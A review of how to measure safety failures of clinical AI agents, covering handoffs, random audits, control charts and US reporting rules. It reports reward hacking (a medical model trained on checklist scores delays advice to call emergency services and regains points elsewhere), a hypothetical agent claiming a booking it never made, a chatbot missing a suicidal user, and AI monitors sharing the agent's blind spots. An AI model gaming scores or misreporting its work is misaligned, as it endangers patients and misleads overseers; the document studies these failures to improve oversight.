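Experience only partly protects radiologists from following wrong AI suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers first showed ten correct suggestions to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. The radiologists had little chance to learn how unreliable the supposed product was, so these figures do not predict how often radiologists would miss the AI's errors in a real clinic.

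Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries*, reports a trial in a children's emergency department in which clinicians edited 48 of 58 AI drafts. They removed 18 of the 22 statements that had no support in the record, but corrected only six of the 22 abbreviations that the model had expanded wrongly. A doctor who has just examined the child can easily notice an invented symptom, but a plausible expansion of an abbreviation reads like ordinary medical language.

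Most of these drafts had therefore been edited, but many errors remained. A hospital that treated edits as proof of careful review would have been too optimistic. The remaining errors seem to have done little harm, since the trial's reviewers found no seriously consequential discrepancy in any of the 117 final records, with or without AI, but the trial was too small to rule out rare, dangerous discrepancies.

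Human review can catch many machine errors. *For the record*, a review of speech technology in healthcare, reports that human review reduced the share of speech-recognition notes with clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. A misheard word often produces an odd sentence, which is easier to spot than a fluent mistake. Careful review also takes time. In a simulation, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note.

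Clinicians also choose which drafts to use. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) used an automated checker to look for errors in 1,570 drafted replies. The checker found 0.27 errors per draft among the 132 that clinicians used and 0.69 among those they discarded, so clinicians seem to have rejected many of the worse drafts. Missed escalations were 1.1 percentage points more common in the drafts they used. That difference amounts to one or two of the 132 messages and could easily be chance, but it fits the pattern of clinicians catching obvious errors more readily than subtle ones.

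### Facts missing from the handoff

The most dangerous error in a handoff may be something the agent left out. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) report that omissions made up between 54% and 86.3% of all errors in three audits of AI-written clinical notes. Researchers disagree about whether omissions are especially hard for people to catch. *For the record* suggests they are, because a reader has to think of a fact that is not on the page. But Fox and colleagues point out that the physicians in Biro and colleagues' experiment caught omissions about as often as factual errors, and missed most of both.

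A second AI model used to check the first can miss omissions. Fox and colleagues removed known facts from clinical notes and had AI reviewers compare each note with a transcript of the consultation. The reviewers were fairly good at finding added or altered statements, but close to chance at telling a note with a missing fact from the complete one.

The reviewers did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, but they still missed most omissions. One version of this method flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 2.7% of complete notes. Another flagged 36.9% and raised false alarms on 6.2%.

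The same method could help a clinician who takes over from an agent. It is hard to tell whether anything is missing from the agent's summary, but a nurse can quickly check the summary against a list of five open obligations. The list has to come from somewhere other than the summary, such as Liu and Liu's ledger, or an obligation missing from the summary may also be missing from the list.

### Returning a case to the agent

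Handoffs from clinician back to machine can fail just as badly. Suppose a nurse takes over the warfarin case and learns by phone that the patient has started an antibiotic. After consulting a doctor, she lowers the dose and books a test for Thursday. She records this in a free-text note and presses "resume". The agent does not read such notes, so the next morning it reminds the patient to take the old dose.

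The same five steps apply, with some changes because the receiver is a machine.

| Step | What it means when the agent receives the case | Example of a breakdown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sent | The clinician states what changed and what the agent should do next. | The nurse presses "resume" without entering the new dose. |
| Received | The information reaches the records that the agent uses. | The nurse enters the dose in a field that the agent cannot read. |
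| Understood | The agent's restated plan matches the clinician's. | The agent lists the new dose but omits Thursday's test. |
| Responsibility accepted | The agent has permission for the task, and a named clinician remains accountable. | Everyone assumes that the agent now owns the case. |
| Action taken | The agent carries out the revised plan, with evidence that it has done so. | The agent reports a booking that it never made. |

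An agent cannot be accountable for a patient as a nurse can, so a person or service has to remain responsible after the agent resumes work. Liu and Liu would require a clinician to check that the conditions for safe delegation hold again, then explicitly renew the agent's authority for stated tasks and a limited period. One improved test result would not be enough to restore that authority.

The cause determines which measure should count the failure. If the nurse never gave the agent the new dose, the case is a handoff breakdown. If the new dose was in the medication list that the agent reads and the agent still repeated the old one, the case is unsafe persistence. A hospital that confused the two might retrain the model when the hospital instead needed a better "resume" button that prompts the nurse to enter what has changed and then shows her the agent's new plan to confirm.

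The alert studies and the I-PASS study don't cover handoffs from a clinician back to a machine, so there is little basis for estimating how common these breakdowns are.

### Lessons from automated cars

Liu and Liu cite research on drivers taking control from automated cars as a precedent for measuring takeovers. In that research, takeover time usually runs from the car's request until the driver starts to steer or brake. Takeover quality is how well the person then drives, for instance whether they check the mirrors, brake too hard or drift out of the lane. Bo Zhang and colleagues' 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds.

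People can take over from an automated system quickly and still perform badly. In 2013 Christian Gold and colleagues gave drivers in a simulator five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle. Drivers with the shorter warning reacted sooner but generally drove worse. In another simulator study, Natasha Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again, long after they had taken hold of the wheel. A clinic should likewise expect a gap between when a nurse accepts a case and when she can manage it well.

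The comparison has limits:

- A driver is already in the car and cannot refuse to take over. A clinician may be treating someone else, and may reasonably decline.
- A driver can see the road. A clinician has to reconstruct weeks of care from records, some of which the agent may have written.
- A poor takeover on the road usually shows within seconds. A poor clinical takeover may not show until a missed test causes harm weeks later.

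The times themselves therefore do not show how quickly a clinician should take over. The right time depends on the patient and could be five minutes for a dangerous potassium result or two days for an overdue routine test.

### Stopping the agent to test the takeover

Liu and Liu propose testing handoffs by interrupting the agent in the middle of a case and asking a clinician to continue. Some interruptions would be random, to measure how well takeovers work in ordinary conditions. Others would be timed for risky moments, such as shortly before the agent would lose its authority because a test was overdue. A system could pass the random tests but fail at the risky moments, when the clinician has more to understand and less time.

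The researchers would vary what the clinician receives. One group would get only the patient's electronic record, and a second would also get the raw log of the agent's actions. A third would get the record and a structured handoff like I-PASS, and a fourth would have additional help following the current state of the case. If clinicians with the raw log did no better than those with only the record, a hospital would know that adding the log is not a sufficient handoff.

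The test would also compare "cold" takeovers, by clinicians new to the case, with "warm" takeovers, by clinicians who have been involved from time to time. Warm takeovers should be faster, but they may not always be better, since a clinician who has already approved the agent's plan may be slower to question it.

The main measurements would be the time from the interruption until a clinician accepts responsibility, how accurately the clinician reconstructs the case, and how many open obligations the clinician recognises and puts in the right order. Researchers would also record workload and the quality of later decisions. Comparing designs by time alone could favour the wrong one. Suppose a case has five open obligations. One nurse accepts it after four minutes and names three of them, while another takes nine minutes and names all five, including the overdue INR test. Unless the patient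 needed help within minutes, the slower takeover was safer. Researchers would need to count incomplete takeovers separately, as they would uncorrected advice.

Some test cases should contain an error or omission in the agent's summary. Otherwise, a structured handoff could look excellent because it helps clinicians absorb the agent's account quickly, even if they would absorb a false account just as quickly. The experiments with AI drafts give good reason to expect that they would.

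Two kinds of interruption, four sets of information and two levels of involvement make 16 combinations. The test would need 320 takeovers to have 20 for each combination, and a clinician could not repeat a case without remembering it. Most hospitals could run only a smaller version, perhaps comparing the handoff they use now with one alternative. Liu and Liu also suggest using handoffs between clinicians as a comparison. If nurses overlook one obligation in five when they take over from an agent, the hospital should also know whether they overlook as many when they take over from a colleague.

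Liu and Liu report no results from such a test. Starting with simulated patients would be safest, because a random interruption in real care could cause a missed treatment. But participants in a simulation, like those in much of the driving research, know that a takeover is coming, so they will be more alert than a nurse handling forty other messages.

### Whether the measures blame clinicians

Detailed handoff records could make it easy to blame whoever opened the last message. If the log shows that a nurse accepted a case at 16:52 and the patient later bled, managers may stop investigating there, and the company that made the agent may point to the same entry. Existing policy encourages this. Ashoo quotes a 2024 statement by the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents American medical regulators, that physicians should be accountable for any harm from their use of AI. Under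 that standard, physicians are responsible for catching the AI's errors, which many of them cannot do reliably, given how few errors reviewers caught in the experiments.

The circumstances of missed messages also suggest that carelessness is often a poor explanation. *Assessment of Health Information Technology–Related Outpatient Diagnostic Delays* describes a VA clinician who received more than 100 notifications a day and missed test results. A clinician covering for a colleague received more than 200 in one day and overlooked an abnormal result. In another case, biopsy results went to a clinician on maternity leave, and nobody had arranged cover. In focus groups run by Hysong, Sawhney and colleagues (2011) for *Understanding the management of electronic test result notifications in the outpatient setting*, VA staff attributed missed alerts to the number of alerts, the way their work was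 organised and the difficulty of tracking follow-up.

A hospital can reduce the risk of unfair blame by recording the conditions of each breakdown: how many people were on duty, how many messages the receiver had waiting, whether the case had a named owner, and whether that person had the authority to act. Suppose 30 of a clinic's 40 breakdowns in a year happened on evenings when one nurse covered three clinics. Adding a second nurse would be the obvious remedy. If breakdowns were just as common on quiet days, the clinic should examine the messages instead.

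Min and Min (2026), in *AI in Long-Term Care*, propose that when a person has to check an AI system's output, the organisation should name the responsible role in advance and give whoever fills it the authority and time to do the checking. Under this rule, if an alert is missed and nobody was assigned to it, the organisation is at fault, regardless of who opened it.

Recording the conditions doesn't guarantee fairness, because managers can ignore them. Clinicians who fear blame may also click "accept" promptly to improve their figures, or refuse difficult cases. Reporting breakdowns by step and clinic instead of by name would weaken both incentives, although investigators would still need to know who was involved in a serious case. Some breakdowns are individual mistakes. In one VA case, a clinician signed a note requesting a correction to an order but didn't make the correction. Even then,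 the system made the mistake easier to miss by accepting the signature as proof of the correction.

If an agent hands over more cases than its reviewers can handle, Liu and Liu would give the agent less to do or the reviewers more help. They warn against the easier solution of suppressing safety-critical alerts, which would reduce the number of recorded breakdowns without making any patient safer.

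## Turning records into rates

The number of recorded handoff breakdowns can fall because staff stop looking for them, or because the agent hands over fewer cases. To find out whether care has become safer, a hospital needs a rate, such as breakdowns per handoff. Both counts take work to obtain, because an agent's log records only some of its failures and clinicians have time to read only a small part of it.

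### What to log and what to divide by

To investigate a single failure, Mui and colleagues would have staff record the clinical facts, the AI tool and its output, the user's role, what happened next and how the problem was detected. Investigators could add the model version, the source of the data and the audit logs. To calculate a rate, the hospital also needs the technical details of successful cases. If it stores the model version only for failures, it can't tell whether a new version fails more often or is used for more patients.

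The available data depend on how clinicians supervise the system. Poursoltan and colleagues point out that when clinicians review every draft, software can record their edits, rejections and review times. When an agent talks to patients on its own, the hospital has to rely on transcripts, escalation records and later follow-up. In *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026), Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues write that reviewers may also need records of the agent's actions and tool calls, because an agent can reach a correct final answer by an unsafe path.

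The table suggests what a hospital would need for each measure.

| Measure | Records | Possible trigger | Denominator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Near miss | Each draft, its final version, and who opened or changed it | A clinician changes a drug, dose or test | Drafts that someone could have acted on |
| Failure to escalate | When each result or message became available, and proof that a person received the case | A dangerous result without a clinician's response by the deadline | Cases that met the condition for escalation |
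| Unsafe persistence | Each recommendation, the facts behind it, and later results | A new result that conflicts with current advice | Cases in which a new fact called for a review of the advice |
| Handoff breakdown | When each case was sent, received and accepted, and evidence of the action taken | An open obligation past its deadline | Attempted handoffs, counted separately in each direction |

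The denominator should come from a source other than the agent. Suppose a laboratory reports 200 dangerous potassium results in a year, but a software fault keeps 20 of them from reaching the agent. The agent escalates 171 of the 180 it receives, so its own log shows a failure rate of 5%. Measured against the laboratory's list, the rate is 14.5%, because 29 of the 200 results never reached a clinician.

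For an agent that follows patients over time, the hospital should also count the months of follow-up. Six failures among 100 patients followed for a year is a rate of 5 per 1,000 patient-months, while six among 300 patients followed for one month is a rate of 20 per 1,000.

### Triggers and expert review

Nobody can read every record, so hospitals use triggers, which are rules or models that flag records for human review. *Two decades of diagnostic safety research* describes electronic triggers that detect warning signs such as an unexpected return to the emergency department. In the usual method for finding adverse events, a nurse uses triggers to screen charts, and a physician then reads the flagged charts to decide whether care harmed the patient.

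A flagged chart doesn't always contain an adverse event. *Predictive values of trigger tools for identifying adverse events in hospitalized patients* (Gutiérrez-Mendoza, Manias and Nicholson, 2025) reviewed 100 studies from 37 countries. On average, 54.5% of the charts flagged by the most common tool, the Global Trigger Tool, contained an adverse event, and the tool flagged 86.6% of the charts that contained one. These averages exclude the two-thirds of studies that reported no predictive values, and readers can't tell how much harm the triggers in those studies missed. The predictive values of individual triggers ranged from 0 to 100%.

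A language model can also be a trigger, and unlike a simple rule it can interpret free text. But the number of cases it flags depends heavily on which model is used and how it is instructed. *Screening for Missed Opportunities for Diagnosis in the ED* tested commercial models on 288 emergency visits. The models were about equally good at distinguishing visits with a missed opportunity from those without, but their thresholds for flagging a visit differed. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an audit of three AI note-writing products in which changing the reviewing model's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. A hospital therefore has to settle on one model and one set of instructions before it starts counting, and start a new series if either changes.

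Experts also make mistakes and disagree with each other. In another audit that Abou Mrad and colleagues describe, three urologists applied the same guidelines to the same transcripts and reached only slight to fair agreement on which AI flags were meaningful. In a study that Poursoltan and colleagues mention, AI extracted quality measures from hospital records, and when it disagreed with the human abstractors, the human was wrong nearly half the time. Two experts should therefore review some of the same cases independently, without knowing whether the trigger flagged them.

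### Random review of unflagged cases

Reviewers who read only flagged cases cannot learn how many the trigger missed. Some systems also send clinicians the cases an AI reviewer is unsure about, but as Abou Mrad and colleagues note, the AI reviewer cannot refer failures it does not recognise. They propose that clinicians also review a random sample of the unflagged cases.

High overall agreement with clinicians can't replace this, because an AI reviewer can achieve it while missing every unsafe note. In a hypothetical example from the same paper, clinicians consider five of 100 notes unsafe. One AI reviewer passes all 100, while another catches all five unsafe notes but wrongly flags five safe ones. Both agree with the clinicians on 95 notes.

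Random review becomes more important when an AI system replaces the person whose work would have revealed its mistakes. In *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (2026), Nash, Vaz and colleagues consider letting AI report normal chest X-rays without a radiologist, which British rules currently prohibit. Hospitals could no longer compare the AI's report with a radiologist's, so Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists report a random selection of the X-rays the AI has called normal.

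### A chatbot for people with Parkinson's disease

*Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot for Parkinson's disease* (Lange, Mardi and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of review on a working system. The chatbot, jAImes, is offered free on the website of Parkinson Stiftung, a German patient foundation. It provides general information from 221 selected documents, and its instructions forbid it to diagnose patients or recommend doses. If a user mentions suicide, it is supposed to respond supportively and immediately direct them to emergency services.

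The study covered all 2,035 conversations from the first 129 days, between November 2025 and March 2026. A separate AI model rated 1,803 of them (88.6%) as good, 224 as partially adequate and eight as inadequate. It also flagged 212 for human review. Users had given negative or mixed feedback on 28 conversations, including 12 that the model had not flagged, which brought the total for review to 224. A researcher set aside those with only non-critical gaps in knowledge and sent 45 to two neurologists, who confirmed five critical events.

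The neurologists then reviewed a random sample of 100 conversations rated good and found four more, a rate of 4% (95% confidence interval 1.6–9.8%).

| Source of the conversations | Critical events | What went wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flags and user feedback | 5 | Three inadequate responses to suicidal thoughts, one false account of a clinical trial, and one exchange that a content filter interrupted |
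| Random sample of those rated good | 4 | An unsuitable drug recommended for Parkinson's dementia, another for tremor, a wrong duration of action, and one drug mistaken for another |

In two of the three conversations about suicide, the chatbot gave emergency contacts but otherwise did not follow its protocol closely enough. In the third, a user expressed suicidal thoughts shortly after a Parkinson's diagnosis, and the chatbot offered no crisis contacts or direct support.

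The triage model flagged that conversation only after the 129 days were over, because the researchers ran it once on the whole collection and nobody monitored conversations as they took place. After finding the statement, the researchers could not contact the user because the service was anonymous. They reconsidered this design and kept it, reasoning that people disclose stigmatised concerns more readily when they are anonymous. The developers strengthened the crisis protocol, and the chatbot passed a retest on the same conversation. A hospital that wants to help such a patient needs an immediate alert as well as a later review.

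Lange and colleagues warn against adding the five and the four events to get an overall rate. The five came from a search of all the flagged conversations, but the four came from a sample of 100 of the 1,803 rated good. If the sample's 4% rate held for all 1,803, about 72 would contain a critical error, with an interval of roughly 30 to 180. Even 72 plus five would not be a reliable total, because the groups could overlap and did not include every conversation. The triage model could flag a conversation it had rated good, and at least eight conversations with lower ratings were in neither group, since 232 had lower ratings but only 224 went to review.

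The study has other limits. The chatbot's developer and the foundation's president were among its authors, although neither judged the conversations. The two neurologists read different halves of the random sample, so the study could not measure how often their independent judgments would have agreed. None of the 100 conversations contained a mishandled mention of suicide, but a sample of that size can't rule out a rate of up to about 3%.

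### How many events the triggers miss

A hospital can estimate its total number of critical events if it counts each record once, as either flagged or unflagged. Suppose triggers flag 2,000 of an agent's 20,000 conversations in a year. Experts read all the flagged conversations and confirm 40 critical events. They also read a random 500 of the 18,000 unflagged conversations and find five more.

| | Flagged | Unflagged |
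| --- | --- | --- |
| Conversations | 2,000 | 18,000 |
| Reviewed | 2,000 | 500 |
| Critical events found | 40 | 5 |
| Estimated total | 40 | 180 |

Five in 500 is 1%, and 1% of 18,000 gives an estimated 180 missed events. Adding the 40 that the triggers caught makes about 220 critical events, so the triggers caught about 18% of them. The 95% interval for the missed events runs from about 77 to 417, so the share caught could be from 9% to 34%. A manager who saw only the 40 confirmed events would estimate the rate at 0.2% of conversations, but the best estimate is 1.1%.

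These triggers are not much better than chance. A random sample of 2,000 conversations would have contained about 22 critical events, compared with the 40 found using the triggers. The hospital should use the five missed cases to look for better triggers, then test the new triggers on a fresh random sample.

Precision improves slowly as the sample grows. If the experts had read 2,000 unflagged conversations and found 20 events, the interval for the missed events would have narrowed to about 117 to 277. If they had read 500 and found none, the upper limit by the same method would still have been about 137 missed events.

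A hospital can review more of the riskiest cases without distorting the rate, as long as it records each case's chance of selection. Chen and colleagues do this by dividing events into groups, sampling each group, and weighting each sampled event by the number of events it represents. Suppose 1,000 of the 18,000 unflagged conversations mention a blood thinner. Experts read 250 of those and find five critical events, then read 250 of the other 17,000 and find one. Each of the five represents four conversations and the last represents 68, so the estimated total is 88 critical events. Without the weights, the estimate would be 216. Because 68 of the 88 come from a single event, the weighted estimate would have a wide uncertainty interval.

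### Detecting change

The number of failures will vary from month to month even if an agent's safety hasn't changed. A control chart, which usually has limits three standard deviations either side of the average, helps a hospital decide which changes to investigate. *Statistical Process Control* (Mohammed, 2024) distinguishes the normal variation of a stable process from variation with a particular outside cause, such as a software update. If the variation is normal, investigating one bad month achieves little, and the hospital has to change the process itself to improve the results.

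A point outside the limits suggests an outside cause, as do eight points in a row on the same side of the average. But a stable process will produce a false alarm about once in 370 points if the data follow a bell curve, according to Mohammed's earlier tutorial *Plotting basic control charts* (2008). A hospital with 25 wards in five divisions would need 31 charts to follow one measure at every level. With four measures and monthly results, it would plot 1,488 points a year and could expect about four false alarms.

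A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart detects small, lasting changes sooner than an ordinary control chart because it adds up departures from a target. Suppose experts review 500 random conversations a month and usually find five failures, but a fault raises the number to eight. An ordinary control chart would have an upper limit of about 11.7, so a steady eight would cause no alarm until the eighth month in a row above the average. A CUSUM chart might add each month's failures minus 6.5 to a running total that cannot fall below zero, and give an alarm when the total exceeds 5. Starting from zero, eight failures a month would bring the total to 1.5, 3, 4.5 and then 6, causing an alarm in the fourth month.

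Sequential probability-ratio tests also accumulate evidence. After each batch of cases, the hospital compares how likely the results so far would be at an unacceptable failure rate and at an acceptable one, and it investigates once the evidence for the unacceptable rate is strong enough. The method accounts for repeated looks at the data, whereas an ordinary significance test run every week would eventually produce a false alarm.

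Abou Mrad and colleagues propose using both methods to track how often clinicians disagree with an AI reviewer on randomly audited cases. More disagreement could mean that the agent, the AI reviewer or the mix of patients has changed. To check whether the AI reviewer has changed, the hospital can have it rescore a fixed set of cases that clinicians have already judged and see whether its scores differ from before.

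Few hospitals have much experience of this. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) examined 25 reviews and found that they consistently recommended monitoring after deployment, but that methods and thresholds for action were poorly standardised and there was little evidence from routine care. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues for tests with known error rates and cites a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a surveillance plan.

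### Faults present from the start

A control chart usually compares a system with its own past. The radiology monitoring programme described in *State of the AI*, for example, uses earlier data to set its limits for counts such as usage. If an agent has failed to escalate one urgent case in ten since its first day, those failures are part of the average and the chart will look stable. Mohammed warns that a process can be in statistical control without being clinically acceptable.

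For example, the triage model rated between 86.1% and 90.3% of the Parkinson's chatbot's conversations good each month, with no detectable change. The critical errors in the random sample occurred from November through February, but a chart of the model's ratings would have given no reason to look for them.

Early data may also be unusual. *Statistical process control for performance monitoring and continuous quality assurance* followed an AI system that outlines organs for radiotherapy. Staff seemed to correct its outlines less in routine use than during initial testing, although the difference was not statistically significant. They may have come to trust the system too much, but the more likely explanation, according to the paper, is that they had taken extra care during testing. A hospital that used the testing period as its baseline could mistake a normal level of correction for an improvement.

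A hospital that sets an acceptable failure rate before an agent starts work can chart the agent's results against that target, not only against its own past results. The hospital also needs to know how often patients are harmed without the agent. One way to find out is to introduce the agent in some clinics first and compare them with the clinics still waiting for it. Reviewers would have to search equally hard for failures in both groups. Clinicians' phone calls and conversations leave fewer records than an agent's messages, so the agent could look worse just because its failures are easier to find.

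Comparing an agent's warnings with what later happened to patients can be misleading. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* gives the example of a model that identifies people at risk of HIV so that doctors can offer preventive drugs. If the drugs work, patients whom the model correctly identified will not become infected, and its predictions will look wrong. Withholding the model's output for randomly chosen patients would solve this, but once the model is part of normal care, those patients could lose a benefit. Such a comparison is easier to justify before clinicians start to rely on the tool, as in the Nairobi trial with hidden alerts.

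### Monitors with the same blind spots

An AI monitor is least useful when it makes the same mistakes as the agent. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), Gorbett, Shaham and Jana express the chance that two models both accept a false statement as

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the models' individual error rates on false statements and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If an agent accepts 10% of false statements, a monitor accepts 5% and their errors are independent, both will accept 0.5%. With a correlation of 0.26, both will accept about 2.2%, more than four times as many. In the worst case, the agent also accepts every false statement that the monitor accepts, and the figure is 5%.

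Choosing a monitor from a different developer, a common suggestion, may not provide an independent check. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer make more similar errors, but so do models that are individually more accurate. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models by reading their internal activity as they judged true and false statements. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 with one method of reading the activity, but the share of false statements that both models accepted barely changed. It fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with that method and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. That share varied much more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%. These were general statements, not medical conversations, but the results suggest that a hospital should choose a monitor for its measured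 accuracy.

The Parkinson's chatbot used an Anthropic model to talk to users and a Mistral model to compile answers from the documents. The triage model was also from Mistral. All four errors it missed concerned drugs, but the study can't show whether a shared weakness was responsible.

Simple rules avoid some of this problem. A program that compares the laboratory's list of dangerous results with when doctors responded uses no medical judgement, so it will not repeat a language model's medical errors. It can still fail for other reasons, such as a changed laboratory code. For failures that take judgement to detect, having clinicians review a random sample of cases remains the best way to measure what the monitor misses.

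### Gaming the measures

Once a hospital or company has a target, people may find ways to meet it without making care safer. Mohammed retells the statistician W. Edwards Deming's example of a factory inspector who falsified defect figures because he feared the plant would close if they exceeded 10%. A control chart of the figures looked stable, but Mohammed shows that a second type of chart, drawn from the same data, has limits of a different width. That difference is a sign of something unusual, which an analyst using only one chart could miss.

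A clinic could improve its escalation figures without falsifying anything by raising the potassium level that requires escalation to a doctor from 6.0 to 6.5. Patients with a result of 6.2 would no longer count in the denominator, and those who weren't escalated would no longer count as failures. To make such changes visible, the clinic should publish the definitions and denominators with each rate, and recalculate old figures whenever a definition changes.

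Developers can also game a measure unintentionally. If they try many sets of instructions and keep the one that an AI reviewer scores highest, they may select for errors that the reviewer overlooks. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe a medical model trained on the total score from a checklist. The model could delay crucial advice, such as calling emergency services, and recover the lost points by adding other recommendations. Its answers became less appropriate after the training, according to a separate set of criteria from physicians.

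Abou Mrad and colleagues would therefore test each new version on cases not used in its development, with assessors who don't know which version they are judging. The test cases lose their value once developers use the results to revise the system, so the hospital needs a continuing supply of new ones.

### Reviewers' time and patients' privacy

If each conversation takes six minutes to review, the 2,500 reviews in the invented example would take 250 hours. The experts could read a random 500 of the 2,000 flagged conversations instead, which would save 150 hours and still give an estimate of the rate. But they would expect to find only about ten of the 40 critical events, and the patients in the other 30 might need help. A hospital that uses triggers to protect individual patients therefore can't sample the flagged cases.

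Research projects can review more of an AI system's output than most clinics can. In a trial of an AI education system for heart patients, described in *Effect of an artificial intelligence health education accurately linking system on self-management*, researchers read every interaction log daily, and two experts review a random 20% of the responses each week. To save reviewers' time, *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026) proposes a way to decide which cases need a clinician, but it calculates only computing costs and doesn't measure clinicians' time.

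A clinic with few reviewers can look for recurring faults without trying to estimate a safety rate. *MATRI* (2026) describes weekly reviews of a maternal health assistant's conversations for this purpose, and explicitly does not use the results to estimate a rate. Such reviews can lead to useful repairs, but they can't show whether the assistant has become safer overall.

False alarms also take up time. Mohammed quotes senior staff at a specialist English hospital whose regulator wrote to them that 46 patients had died, compared with 27.8 predicted by a statistical model. The staff spent more than 50 hours reviewing data and preparing a reply, and concluded that their results were among the best in the country. That is the hospital's own account, but it shows why a signal should prompt a quick data check before a full investigation.

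Thorough review also requires strangers to read what patients have told an agent in confidence. Anonymity protects patients but limits what a hospital can measure. Lange and colleagues could not link conversations by the same person, so they could not tell whether a few users accounted for many of the conversations. A hospital that cannot link conversations would also miss unsafe persistence when the old advice is in one conversation and the new symptom is in another. One compromise is to give reviewers a code in place of each patient's name and let a designated clinician identify the patient if someone is in danger. Patients should know this before they decide what to tell the agent.

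### Events that leave no record

Neither triggers nor random samples can find an event that is missing from the records. A patient may stop using the agent before mentioning chest pain, or a nurse may correct its advice by telephone without making a note. Reviewers also miss events when they see only part of the record. For example, an AI note-writer may omit a doctor's advice to seek emergency care if chest pain returns, and a reviewer who reads only the note cannot detect the omission. Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore want evaluations to state whether reviewers could see the transcript, the recording or the agent's actions.

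Other sources can fill some of these gaps. A clinic can compare its patient register with the agent's log to find people the agent never contacted, and check hospital admissions for patients whose conversations seemed uneventful. It can also telephone a random sample of patients and ask whether they received advice they could not follow, or waited for a call that never came. Some will not answer, and those too ill to answer may be the ones who came to harm, so the clinic should find out what happened to everyone who did not answer instead of leaving them out of the rate.

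## Who receives and investigates these events

When a hospital discovers that its AI agent has failed a patient, it should tell someone who can fix the cause or warn other hospitals. That could be its own software team, the company that made the agent, or a regulator. But reporting laws deal mainly with deaths and serious injuries, so a hospital often doesn't have to report near misses, failures to escalate, outdated advice or handoff breakdowns.

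### What American law requires

Hospitals and manufacturers have different duties under FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*. A hospital that suspects a medical device contributed to a death must tell the FDA and the manufacturer within 10 working days. If it suspects a device contributed to a serious injury, it must tell the manufacturer, or the FDA if it doesn't know who made the device. It does not have to report a malfunction that hurt nobody, even a dangerous one, but it can do so through the FDA's MedWatch programme. Doctors' offices do not have these duties.

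Manufacturers also have to report malfunctions that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if they happened again. They usually have 30 days, but only five working days if they must act to prevent substantial harm to the public. According to FDA guidance, a trend analysis can reveal this need, so a pattern of small failures could require an urgent report. The regulation (eCFR, *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*) also requires the manufacturer to investigate each event, evaluate its cause and try to obtain any information the hospital left out.

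The 30-day reporting period begins when any employee of the manufacturer learns of a reportable event. A pharmacist's phone call about a dangerous draft counts as a complaint, and the manufacturer must evaluate whether to report it. A hospital can therefore start a formal assessment by telling the manufacturer about a near miss. But a manufacturer that stores an agent's logs without reading them may have evidence of a malfunction and still not be "aware" of it under this definition.

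The table applies these rules to four invented events, assuming that the agent is a medical device and nobody was seriously injured.

| Event | Must anyone report it? | Who could fix the cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Near miss: a pharmacist deletes a dangerous dose that the agent drafted. | The manufacturer must, if it learns of the event and a repeat of the malfunction would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone. | The manufacturer |
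| Failure to escalate: the agent sends an urgent alert to an inbox that nobody checks. | Probably not, if the software worked as intended. | The hospital |
| Unsafe persistence: the agent repeats old advice because the hospital changed a laboratory code. | Probably not, if the hospital's change was the only cause. | The hospital's software staff |
| Handoff breakdown: a nurse and the agent each leave a blood test to the other. | Probably not, if the manufacturer attributes it solely to user error. | The hospital and the manufacturer |

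The last case depends on how the manufacturer interprets user error. The FDA recognises that user errors often result from poor design, and user error can also count as the cause of a reportable death or injury. But FDA guidance quoted by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, does not require a report if user error was the sole cause and nobody died or was seriously injured. So if no serious harm followed, a manufacturer could blame a nurse for misreading a handoff message and not report it, even if most nurses would have misread it.

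It is also unclear when an AI system's mistake counts as a malfunction. A manufacturer that expects its agent to miss one urgent case in 100 could argue that the agent is performing as intended when it misses one. The rule does not state how many misses would make it a malfunction.

### Tools outside device law

Many AI tools for documentation and administration fall outside the FDA's authority, and Joyce and colleagues point out that some fall outside federal regulation entirely. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 also excludes some software that advises clinicians from FDA oversight. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for the advice. The exclusion does not cover software that advises patients directly.

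One agent may therefore perform some tasks that device law covers and others that it does not. Recommending a warfarin dose to a patient would probably be a device function, while drafting a letter to the patient's doctor might not be. Leaving a recent bleed out of the letter could be as dangerous as recommending a wrong dose, but the company might have no duty to report or investigate the omission. The hospital would then have to rely on its contract to get the company's help.

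The FDA is still considering how to regulate newer systems. In August, the FDA (2026) requested comments on a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which covers agents and monitoring after a product is on the market. The paper is not guidance, changes no policy and does not address whether the FDA would need new legal powers.

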